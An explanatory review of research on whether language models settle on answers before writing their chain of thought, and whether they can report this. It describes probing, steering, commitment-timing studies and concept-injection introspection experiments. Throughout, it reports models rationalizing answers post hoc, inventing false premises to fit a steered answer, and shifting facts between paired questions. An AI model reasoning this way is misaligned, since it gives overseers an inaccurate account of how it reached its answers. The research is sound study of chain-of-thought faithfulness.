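# Whether language models know that their answer preceded their stated reasoning

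## The question, and what "knowing" could mean here

Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out their reasoning before they give an answer. Studies of the models' internals suggest that the answer sometimes forms before the model writes the first step, even though readers naturally assume the written reasoning is how the model reached it. This raises two questions about machine self-knowledge: whether the model has any access to the order of events, and how far anyone should trust what it says about that order.

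Suppose someone asks a model whether 221 is prime and tells it to think step by step. Before the model writes anything, a researcher can already read the answer "no" from its internal state. The model then writes that 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 do not divide 221, that 13 does, since 13 × 17 = 221, and finishes with "so it is not prime". Every line is true, but the last presents the answer as a result of the divisions, even though the "no" was there before them. Whether the model knows that the answer came first depends on what "know" means, and it could easily know in one sense and not in another.

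### Inside the model

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it runs one calculation over all the text so far, called a forward pass, which gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Writing a few lines of trial division takes dozens of these passes. The model completes a full pass over the question before it writes the first word of its reasoning, and that pass may be enough to answer a short question.

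Nearly all current models are transformers, a design that stacks many layers of calculation. Each position in the text has its own long list of numbers, and every layer reads the list and adds something to it. In the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the step looks like this, leaving out some rescaling:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the set of lists after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the running total after attention has added its part. The numbers in these lists are the model's activations. Attention (Attn) fetches information from other positions in the text, while the MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on each position separately. In models that generate text, attention fetches information only from earlier positions. The calculation at the word "13" can therefore draw on activations from the question, but nothing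 the model writes later can alter those activations. An early "no" remains in the activations where it formed, though the model may not use it again.

Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle whose short sides measure 5 and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model typically writes out Pythagoras' theorem, gets 13 cm for the third side, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. This text can help the model reach the answer, because each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so it can use the written 13 when it adds the sides. But the model picks this text token by token like any other, and nothing in its design forces the text to be a record of the underlying calculation.

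To see underneath, researchers use probes. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read one piece of information from activations. A common recipe takes several hundred yes-or-no questions, records the activations at the last token before the reasoning starts, averages them separately for the questions that ended in "yes" and in "no", and subtracts one average from the other:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

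The result is a direction, w, in the space of activations. For a new question, the researcher predicts the answer from which way the activations lean along w. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this with five small open models. They used the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:" and could predict the eventual answer well on most of their tasks.

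A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the model, which may never use it. Barez and colleagues also warn in their survey that a probe can detect something that is only correlated with its target. In the prime-number case, the probe might have learned to detect even numbers, most of which are not prime, and it would then be no use for 221, which is odd. One check is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and compare its accuracy with that of the real one. If the gap is small, the real probe's accuracy may come from its own flexibility.

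Steering gets closer to cause and effect. The researcher adds a vector v to the activations while the model runs, scaled by a strength α:

h̃ = h + αv

If pushing along the "yes" direction changes the model's answer, that is evidence that the direction influences the answer. It is weaker evidence of how it does so, because a single push can change several features of the model's state at once. A direction that works for one task may also do nothing in another.

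### Reasoning that comes after the answer

What happens in the 221 example is usually called post-hoc reasoning. The term is older than language models, but Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave it its current meaning in this field: reasoning "produced after a certain conclusion has already been guaranteed". They tested for it through the model's behavior, by cutting a chain of thought short or inserting a mistake and checking whether the final answer changed. They also pointed out that the reasoning always comes before the answer on the page, and that this order doesn't show whether the reasoning caused the answer.

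The definition concerns timing. Faithfulness, meaning whether the reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer, is a separate question. Lanham and colleagues state that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning that isn't post-hoc can be unfaithful in other ways.

An explanation written after the answer can still be faithful. Suppose that while processing the question, the model in effect divided 221 by 13, got 17, and arrived at "no". When it then writes out that division, it describes a calculation that took place, though the failed divisions by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 may have played no part in the answer. Now suppose the "no" came from memory, because 221 appears in many lists of numbers that look prime but aren't. The model writes the same correct divisions, word for word, but they had nothing to do with the answer. This is rationalization, which means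 presenting reasons as if they had produced a conclusion when they did not.

Some would object to the first case. Barez and colleagues set as one condition for a faithful chain of thought that the conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning, and they name post-hoc rationalization as a way to fail it. The recited division by 13 fails this condition if "the reasoning" means the written words, but passes if it means the process they describe. The second reading seems better for questions about honesty, because a person who works something out silently and then explains it has not misled anyone about their reasons. They would mislead someone only by implying that they were working it out as they spoke.

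The word "guaranteed" is also rather strong for what researchers find inside models. Cox and colleagues speak of a pre-committed answer, and they separate two questions that "guaranteed" combines, namely whether an answer forms before the reasoning and whether contrary reasoning can still overturn it. A model may form an early "no" on 221 and then change it after a division error.

### Four senses of "the model knows"

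In the weakest sense, a model knows that its answer came first if the answer was present inside it before the reasoning. "Present" here refers to statistical information. Two variables share information when learning the value of one reduces uncertainty about the other. The standard formula is I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If the activations before the first division reduce the uncertainty about the final answer to almost nothing, the answer was present. Presence in this sense is little evidence of belief. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a small model favoured "yes" over "no" at each token of its response, and found that the preference usually became stable before the answer was visible. They describe it only as a preference between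 specified wordings. It matched whatever the model was going to say, including when that was wrong.

A model can have an answer early without using it in its reasoning. Asked whether 221 is prime, it might represent "no" before writing anything, then work through the divisions, find 13 × 17, and reach "no" again independently. One can test this by steering the early "no" towards "yes". If the divisions are still correct and the model still concludes "not prime", the early answer had no effect on either.

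If the text instead changes to fit the early answer, that answer has influenced the reasoning, which is a richer sense of knowing. The steered model might wrongly write that 13 × 17 is 231, find no divisor, and declare 221 prime. Cox and colleagues saw real models do similar things. When they steered one towards "yes" on a sports question, it wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used that to conclude "yes". They acknowledge that they kept steering throughout the response, including the final answer, so some of the effect may have come from steering the answer word directly rather than from an early decision.

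The step from presence to influence fits well with the philosopher Cameron Yetman's account of representation. In *Representation in large language models* (2025), a state inside a system represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour towards the thing, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about both the streets and the ink it was printed with, but it represents only the streets because people use only that information to find their way. A "no" that has no effect is like the information about the ink. If the "no" shapes the divisions, it meets more of the conditions, and it is fair to say that the model represents 221 as not prime.

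A model can have an early answer without representing that it has one. "221 is not prime" is a thought about a number, whereas "I already had 'no' before I started dividing" is about the thinker's own state at an earlier time. The second thought is a second-order representation, an internal state about another internal state, and having an early answer does not guarantee that the model has such a representation. Cox and colleagues concluded that their probes had found general concepts such as "implausible" or "anachronistic", active in the context of a particular question, rather than a feature with the content "my answer is A". Those concepts are enough to fix the answer, but none of them is about having an answer. Yetman makes the broader point that representations need not be open to introspection. One of his examples is the parse tree, the grammatical structure that a listener's mind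 builds for each sentence without the listener noticing.

Second-order states also come in degrees. A model might represent that the question about 221 is settled, or easy, without representing when it became so. That state would let the model express confidence, but it would not amount to knowing that the answer preceded the reasoning, because a model that had just found the factor 13 by actually dividing would be in the same state. Knowing in this second-order sense matters most for judging whether a misleading account is a lie or a confabulation, since only a liar believes that the account is false.

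In the last sense, the model must also be able to report that its answer came first, and the report must depend on its having represented that fact. A model could fail either condition. For example, it may register something about its own state and never report it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) suggests how that could happen. The researchers altered a model's activations at one of ten places in a text and asked it to name the place or answer "none". One small group of attention heads (the units in each layer that fetch information from elsewhere in the text) influenced whether the model reported a change, and a different group helped select the place. The researchers could suppress the report by interfering with the first group, even while the second was still supplying the location. Something similar could stop a model from reporting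 an early "no" that it had registered.

The other failure is a report that isn't based on what the model did. People often say they saw an answer at once, and a model that has read a lot of human writing can say the same. The report would even be true in the case of 221.

These senses do not build strictly on one another. A model could detect its early "no", set it aside, and actually work through the divisions. It would then know that it had an answer first, even though that answer did not affect the text.

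### Four criteria for a report about order

A true report, then, is not enough. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, offers the most useful list of requirements. It sets four criteria that a model's description of its own internal state must meet before it counts as introspective awareness. Suppose that after the divisions someone asks the model how it reached its answer, and it replies, "I had already settled on 'no' before I wrote the first step."

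The model's report is accurate only if the answer did come before the stated reasoning. If the activations did not determine the answer until the model wrote the division by 13, the report is false, however candid it sounds. A researcher therefore has to establish the order independently before grading the report.

Grounding requires that the description depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. Lindsey's example of an accurate but ungrounded report is a model that calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to. The parallel here is a model that has learned to say that it usually knows the answer in advance. The requirement is stricter for a report about order, which must depend on when the answer formed as well as on what it was. An ideal test would compare two runs with the same question, written steps and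 final answer, where the answer formed early in one run and late in the other. A grounded report would differ between them. A model that says "I had it already" whenever it is confident now would give the same reply in both runs, as would one that works the question out afresh when asked.

Internality requires that the influence run inside the model and not through the text it has produced. This requirement is based on the idea of privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger: people can tell that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while others have to infer it from outward signs. Some definitions are less strict. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state through a causal process that links the two.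 They reported that a model could correctly identify its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens, after writing a sentence. Later experiments found that its reports followed the style of the sentence and not the setting, so any reader could have made the same guess. Lindsey's criterion excludes such reports because they depend on the text the model has produced.

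The transcript about 221 shows divisions first and a verdict last, so a model that only reread its own text would report that the divisions came first. A report that the verdict came first would contradict the transcript, but it could still be a guess from the question, since anyone might suppose that a capable model recognises 221 on sight. For this reason, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) insist in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection must not be solvable from cues in the input, and they judge the current evidence insufficient to show that language models monitor their own states.

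Metacognitive representation, the fourth criterion, corresponds to the second-order sense of knowing. The model's description must come from an internal representation of its state that it has formed by the time it speaks, not from the state directly producing the words. Lindsey imagines researchers stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The sentence is true, but the model didn't recognise what it was thinking about until it had finished the sentence. Similarly, a model asked which answer it had in mind before the divisions might say "no" only because "no" is still the strongest candidate for the next word.

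Lindsey's remedy is to ask questions whose answers cannot come directly from the state in question. In the 221 case, one such question is whether the model had settled on an answer before it began to divide. The correct reply is "yes" but the stored answer is "no", so a model that merely repeated the stored answer would get the question wrong. A correct "yes" would still be indirect evidence, since the model might say "yes" by default, and a fair test would need matching cases in which the answer formed late. Lindsey concedes that his own experiments do not directly show metacognitive representations either.

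## How researchers tell that an answer came before the reasoning

Suppose a model reports that it had settled on "no" before it divided 221 by anything. The transcript can't show whether it had, because the reasoning always comes first on the page. Researchers have tried removing the reasoning to see whether the answer stays the same, predicting the answer from activations recorded before the reasoning starts, and altering those activations to see whether the answer changes. Their results don't fully agree, mostly because an answer can come "before" the reasoning in more than one way.

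### Taking the reasoning away

Cox and colleagues ran the removal test on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism (a man at the bombardment of Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone), whether a sentence about sport is plausible, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a conclusion follows from a few facts about the order of three objects. They tested five models on each task, which gave 20 pairings of model and task. For each pairing, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, replaced its reasoning with three dots, and made it go straight to the words "So the best answer is:". In 18 pairings, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases. The two exceptions were both on the sport task, where Google's Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed 32%.

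The models usually didn't need their written reasoning to reach the answer, but that doesn't show that they had the answer before the reasoning. A model that skips to the answer line can work out the answer there, even if it relied on the text in an ordinary run. The logical deduction results reinforce this doubt. Qwen 2.5 3B got 83% of those questions right with reasoning and 72% without, yet none of its 50 answers changed when the researchers removed its reasoning. Cox and colleagues point out that the two tests used different prompts. The removal test kept four worked examples with their reasoning intact, while the accuracy test stripped the reasoning from the examples too. The worked examples may have helped the model do the task without writing anything down.

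The researchers then had GPT-5 make small edits to each model's own reasoning, such as adding a negation or changing a word, so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The models changed between 52% and 78% of their answers on the anachronism task, although they had hardly needed the reasoning there.

Tests that corrupt the reasoning can also mislead. Many of them damage one part of a finished chain of thought, give the chain back to a model, and treat that part as important if accuracy falls. But chains from standard mathematics benchmarks usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24", which a small model may copy. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured how much this distorts the results on school-level word problems. Corrupting the last third of the chain lowered Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed only the final answer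 line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. The model answered correctly 95% of the time when the steps were wrong but the last line was right, and 40% of the time when the steps were right but the last line was wrong.

A researcher who damaged the early steps of such a chain and saw no change might therefore conclude that the model had its answer before it wrote them, when it had only copied the answer from the last line. Garcia found the opposite pattern on artificial problems whose chains did not end by restating the answer, where damaging the first third of the chain cut the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, another small model, from 80% to 3%. Larger models copy less, and Qwen 2.5 32B followed a wrong last line only 1% of the time. Cox and colleagues' tests largely avoid the problem, since neither the three dots nor the misleading chains they use contain an answer to copy.

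### Reading the answer before the first step

Probing has the advantage of leaving the model's run undisturbed. Cox and colleagues' probe is the direction w described earlier, which points from "no" towards "yes". They built one direction for each layer from 500 questions and tested it on 500 others. If x stands for the activations on a new question, the score is the cosine of the angle between x and w:

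s = cos(x, w) = (x · w) / (‖x‖ ‖w‖)

A higher score means the activations lean more towards "yes". The researchers shuffled whether option A or option B meant "yes", so a probe could not succeed by predicting the letter.

They summarised each probe's performance with a measure called AUC. It is the probability that a question the model goes on to answer "yes" will score higher than one it goes on to answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across the five models, the probe results and the two text tests came out as follows:

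| Task | Probe AUC | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The researchers chose the best layer for each pairing using the same test questions they report results on, so the true figures are probably a little lower. Even so, the top two rows are striking. Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered only 67% of the anachronism questions correctly, but the probe still reached an AUC of 0.988, so it was detecting the answer the model was going to give rather than the correct one. A probe that detected the correct answer would have failed on the many questions the model was about to get wrong.

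Written reasoning helped most overall on logical deduction, and the activations at the starting point were least informative there. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models worked out their answers on this task while writing.

These models are small, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and every question had two possible answers. *Reasoning Theater*, a paper from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, covers two much larger models: DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Both are reasoning models, meaning their developers used reinforcement learning to make them reason at length before answering. At points along each chain of thought, the researchers compared a probe's prediction, an answer they forced the model to give on the spot, and the guess of a second model that saw only the text so far.

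On multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer often matched the final answer from the start, while the second model matched it only later. On one history question, the probe gave a high-confidence prediction before the prompt had ended. The model then wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went over each option several times. On graduate-level science questions, which need several steps, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. Larger models also reached their answers earlier than smaller ones on the recall questions, presumably because they had memorised more.

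Accuracy depended heavily on the type of probe. A probe that combined information from many tokens predicted the final answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over the whole chain, while one that read a single token reached about 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. A probe's failure to find an answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is absent.

### Pushing on the answer

To test whether the early answer influences the final one, Cox and colleagues steered their models along w at every token after the prompt. They varied the strength α in steps of 2, up to 20 to push towards "yes" and down to −20 to push towards "no". They used only questions the model had answered correctly, so every flip produced an error. Any hard enough push will disrupt a model, and a model reduced to guessing will flip about half its answers on a balanced two-way task, so the researchers also pushed equally hard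 in random directions at right angles to w for comparison. The share of answers flipped by random pushes levelled off at around 50%, but pushing along w flipped more in every pairing. The gap was widest for the two largest models, which largely withstood the random pushes.

The steered models' written reasoning is more revealing than the flips. In one question, Mya finished a golf tournament below Ada, and Mel finished above Ada. When steered towards "yes" on whether Ada came first, Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote that Mel finished above Ada, "which means Ada finished above Mel", and concluded that Ada could have won. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, meaning only that the text contains a made-up premise that supports the answer. They make no claim about whether the model was aware of making it up. In another case, Gemma 2 2B correctly restated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall,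 then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

The researchers used GPT-5-mini to sort the steered errors. In a random sample of 200, it found 47 with a false premise and a conclusion that followed from it, 40 with true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 with both faults. (It labelled the other five as sound reasoning, which must be a mistake, since all the answers were wrong.) Errors with both faults became more frequent as the steering got stronger, which suggests that the steering was simply damaging the model. The first group, about a quarter of the sample, is harder to explain that way, because a damaged model would be unlikely to keep producing falsehoods that fit the new answer. These cases show that a state resembling an early answer can distort the reasoning. The experiment doesn't test whether the model's own early answers do the same without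 steering.

The limes case is harder to interpret. Cox and colleagues take it as a sign that the answer can reach the last line without going through the written reasoning. But their steering of the answer word could equally have produced the "no", which is the weakness noted earlier. Stopping the steering before the answer phrase would distinguish the two explanations, but they leave that test for later work.

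Some evidence suggests that the effect extends beyond two-way questions. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* covers three model families and identifies a direction, at the end of each answer option's text, that represents the model's belief in that option. Steering along this direction towards a chosen option led the models to write reasoning supporting that option. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on step-by-step mathematics, which is consistent with the probes' weak performance on logical deduction.

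Reasoning models may respond differently to steering. Cox and colleagues tried GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller relative of the model in Goodfire's study, and found that steering along w had little more effect than steering in a random direction, even on anachronisms, where the probe still had an AUC above 0.9. They speculate that such models depend more on the text they write.

In arithmetic, too, researchers have found information in a model's activations that they could not use to change its answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied multi-digit addition in versions of the open model Olmo 3 7B taken from successive stages of its training. Probes at the end of the prompt predicted whether a column would receive a carried 1 with a little over 70% accuracy, against 57% for always choosing the more common case. Dalton then shifted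 the activations to the value typical of the opposite carry, which should have changed one digit of the sum, but the shift had no more effect than random pushes of the same size. Replacing whole stretches of activations with those from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the predicted sum in 64 test pairs. These failures don't prove that the model doesn't use the information, because the carry mechanism may be spread over many tokens and layers.

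### When the answer settles

So far the comparison has been between the moment before the reasoning and the end. An answer can also form partway through, in which case some of the reasoning comes before it and some after. Zhang and colleagues give the clearest definitions for measuring this. They write the model's preference at token t as:

δ_t = S_t(yes) − S_t(no)

Here S_t(yes) is the logarithm of the total probability that the model would continue with one of a fixed set of phrases meaning "yes", and S_t(no) is the same for "no". Answer onset is the first token at which a program reading the text can tell what the answer is. Commitment time is the first token before onset at which the model favours its eventual answer with |δ_t| of at least 2, which corresponds to about 88% confidence, provided the preference never switches again before onset. The lead is the distance between them:

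lead = answer onset − commitment time

Computing δ requires no probe because it comes directly from the model's own probabilities. With this definition, researchers also avoid mistaking a repeated ending for evidence of an early decision. A model that always picks its most probable next token will reproduce the same ending every time it is restarted from the middle of its own response, whether or not it decided early.

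In the basic experiment, Qwen3 4B had to say whether the sum of four numbers is even, in five lines ending with a verdict. On average, the model committed at around token 26, more than halfway through, and the verdict became readable at token 43, a mean lead of 17 tokens. When it had to say which of two sums is larger, it committed almost at the start, with a mean lead of 31 tokens out of about 37. Zhang and colleagues stress that a positive lead doesn't show that the remaining text is a rationalization. Steering nudged δ but rarely changed which answer the model favoured, and it did not reliably change what the model finally wrote. Commitment time can only be determined afterwards, because it depends on the preference not switching later.

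In longer chains of thought, a large share of the text can come after the model has settled on its answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut each chain off after every sentence, made the model answer, and looked for the sentence that produced the largest jump in confidence. In one set of mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically more than four times the size of the next largest. Gemma 4 26B often reached this point after 13% to 23% of its tokens, depending on the benchmark, and GPT-OSS 20B reached it after 43% to 68%. Much of the later text was hedging and re-checking, which didn't change the answer.

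These figures describe commitment during the reasoning, because the researchers dropped every case in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. Their evidence that the later text hardly matters is also a bit weaker than they suggest. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, GPT-OSS 20B kept its answer 95% of the time, compared with 61% when they altered numbers before it. But when they altered 50% of the later numbers, it kept its answer only 72% of the time. Some of those changed answers may be Garcia's effect again, since the later text often repeats the answer and the researchers may have altered it there. The comparison is also uneven, because the model still had all the earlier reasoning when the later text was altered, but had none of the later text when the earlier reasoning was altered.

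*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a less abrupt process when GPT-OSS 20B chose moves in a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. The researchers forced the model to choose among the four directions at many points in its reasoning, and counted it as committed once its preferred move stopped changing. The median commitment came about halfway through, with 50.6% of the trace still to follow. Early on, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 of a blind guess, and it changed its preference six times on average before settling. The same model appears to decide suddenly in the other study and gradually in this one. The two studies used different tasks and also defined commitment differently, with the other study using the largest jump and this one the last switch.

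Dalton's study of addition shows that an early answer may not last. The models could often give the correct sum when asked at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. Their accuracy dropped sharply a few steps into the reasoning, stayed low through much of it, and recovered only towards the end. Dalton counted an answer as settled at a given point if it was correct there and at every later point. Halfway through, between 0% and 18.8% of runs had settled, depending on which version of the model wrote the reasoning and which one read it.

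This result seems to contradict the other commitment studies, partly because of how Dalton counted. A run that settled early on a wrong sum never counts as settled, whereas Zhang, Scalena and Okcu and their colleagues followed the model's eventual answer, right or wrong. Interrupting an addition can also mislead, because a model stopped in the middle of a column has just written a partial result and may give that number when asked for the sum. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the model lost the answer, as Dalton acknowledges. But the finding does show that a model may be able to give the right answer before it reasons without having settled on it, because its later text can lead it away from that answer and back again.

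The task also strongly affects how much of a chain of thought follows the answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared internal and written timing in nine models on seven benchmarks and found that the two agreed on 62% of steps on average. In one model the figure was 4% on a planning task and 90% on a broad test of knowledge. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the internal signal had already stabilised while the model kept writing. But their signal is the probability of the correct answer, so it is of little use for finding when a model settled on a wrong one. Garcia, who worked mainly with arithmetic word problems, reports early commitment in fewer than 5% of cases when models wrote their own solutions. Together with Goodfire's results, these findings suggest that early answers are common when a model can recall or recognise the answer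 and much rarer when it has to calculate.

### Yes to both questions

All of these experiments interfere with the model or look inside it, but researchers can also show that a model contradicts itself using only ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", in separate conversations. Answering "yes" to both or "no" to both is a contradiction. Unlike experiments that plant a cue in the prompt, this one doesn't push the model towards either answer.

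Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly said "no" in 198 of 200 attempts, with arguments about the two hemispheres. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly said "no" in 126 of 200 attempts, often arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In other pairs, models changed the facts between questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dated an obscure Tamil film to before or after 1999, depending on which date would make "yes" the answer.

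Some contradictions happen by chance, so the researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, the model had to lean towards "yes" or "no" on that whole type of question, and this lean had to favour the wrong answer on the question it got wrong more often. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The researchers also estimate that about 2% of their questions are ambiguous, enough to account for the lowest rates.

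The natural reading is that the model leans towards an answer and then finds reasons for it. Arcuschin and colleagues consider another explanation, in which the wording of a question affects which facts the model recalls, and the model reasons from those facts to the wrong answer without having leaned towards it first. This could explain many of the pairs in which the facts changed, and in the typical model about half of the unfaithful pairs showed only a change of facts. It doesn't explain the pairs in which the model kept the same facts but changed its argument, which made up 18% of the unfaithful pairs in the typical model.

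To test whether the model's lean towards "yes" or "no" exists before the reasoning, the researchers trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to predict how often it says "yes" to a given type of question, such as which of two books is longer. They tested the probes on subjects left out of the training, and the best one explained about two-thirds of the variation between types. This is evidence of a bias before the first step, but the probe did not predict the answer to any single question. A general lean towards "no" on questions about latitude is much weaker than a decision that the salt flat is not south of the river. The researchers also did not steer the model along the probe's direction to see whether the contradictions would go away.

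### Four meanings of "preceded"

In the 221 example, a researcher could stop the model before it writes the first division and demand an answer. If it replies "no", the answer was already available. Removing the reasoning and forcing an early answer both test for this. An available answer can still change later, as the additions in Dalton's study show.

The early answer was predictive if an observer could have forecast the final "no" from the activations before the first division. The model need not have decided on an answer by then. A general tendency to say "no" to questions about primes would make the forecast better than chance, much as the leaning on latitude does, even if the model hadn't yet processed the number 221.

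The early state causes the answer only if changing it changes the answer. The evidence for this is thinner. The best evidence is Cox and colleagues' steering, though the doubt about the answer word remains unresolved. In GPT-OSS 20B, the anachronism probe predicted answers that the researchers could not change.

An answer is fixed in a weak sense if it doesn't change again during a run, and in a strong sense if it would also survive contrary reasoning. The commitment studies mostly establish the weak sense. In Cox and colleagues' tests on anachronisms, the models' answers were already available before the reasoning, predicted the final answers almost perfectly and appeared to influence them, yet a few misleading edits overturned more than half. An answer can also become fixed only after some reasoning. Gemma 4's answers didn't change after it had written a fifth of its reasoning, but in the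 cases that Scalena and colleagues kept, the model had needed that first fifth.

A model's reports that its answer came before its reasoning are true under different conditions, depending on what they say. "I suspected it wasn't prime before I started dividing" requires little more than an early leaning specific to this question. "I had already settled on 'no'" is true only if the answer was already fixed. A researcher who checked that second report only with a probe at the start of the reasoning would accept it too often, because the probe can also detect a leaning that could still change.

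## How reliably models report their own internal states

Researchers can sometimes use a probe to see that a model had reached its answer before it wrote out its reasoning. Whether the model could report this depends partly on how well it can report its internal states in general. That is hard to test in conversation, because a model trained on many human descriptions of thinking can produce a convincing one whether or not it is true. Researchers get around this in two main ways. They plant a known state in the model and ask whether it detects anything, or they ask the model to predict its own behaviour and check whether it does better than an outsider with the same information. Both methods have produced positive results, but researchers disagree about what those results mean.

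### Planting a thought

Lindsey planted thoughts in nine Claude models. For a thought about bread, he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and recorded its activations just before it replied. He then subtracted its average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread":

v_bread = a_bread − mean(a_other words)

The subtraction removes what the prompts have in common and leaves a vector that represents bread. Lindsey made vectors for 50 random words this way. Adding one to the model's activations is ordinary steering, but Lindsey did it to test whether the model would detect the change. He called the method concept injection.

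Researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while the model replied. Another Claude model graded the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and identify the concept correctly. In one trial that failed the ordering condition, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense, and only then reported an injected thought, which any reader could have inferred from the text.

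Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the vector at the best strength and layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models (those Anthropic had released) never claimed to detect one. Such a claim from these models was therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a denial was only weak evidence against one. Some denials were plainly wrong. When Lindsey injected the vector for "ocean", one model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

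To check whether the vectors simply made the model more inclined to say "yes", Lindsey injected them while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it would normally answer "no". It said "yes" no more often than before. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test in which Mistral 22B, a smaller open model, did not pass this check. Injection pushed it towards "yes" about as strongly when it was asked whether 1 + 1 = 3 as when it was asked about the injection.

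Detecting the injection is better evidence of introspection than naming the concept. A model could name bread, just as it named love in Lindsey's example, because the vector makes it more likely to say the word. The vector doesn't obviously make it more likely to say that someone has tampered with it. It might do so indirectly, because answering "yes" lets the model go on to talk about bread. Lindsey therefore tried a version of the prompt that let the model discuss any concept if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

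Even the successful replies contained claims that Lindsey couldn't check. One described the thought as "a gentle intrusion or a whisper". He warns that such details may be invented, perhaps because the prompt encourages them. A reader can't tell from the reply which parts are well founded, like the "yes", and which may be invented.

The ability also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, two of 50 replies suggested it had noticed the concept. The 20% figure is a poor guide to what current models can do, because Opus 4.1, the newest model he tested, dates from 2025, and success among the other models didn't closely follow general capability.

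### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injected thought in 54% of its coherent replies and Llama in 32%. Qwen named the right concept in at most 14% of replies and Llama in at most 13%. Neither model reported a thought in the trials without an injection, though Qwen had only 30 such trials and Llama only 50.

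Lederman and Mahowald conclude from the models' wrong guesses that the models detected that something had happened without detecting what it was. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21%. The remaining wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. A model with partial access to the concept should instead guess something related, as a person who glimpses a trumpet might say "horn".

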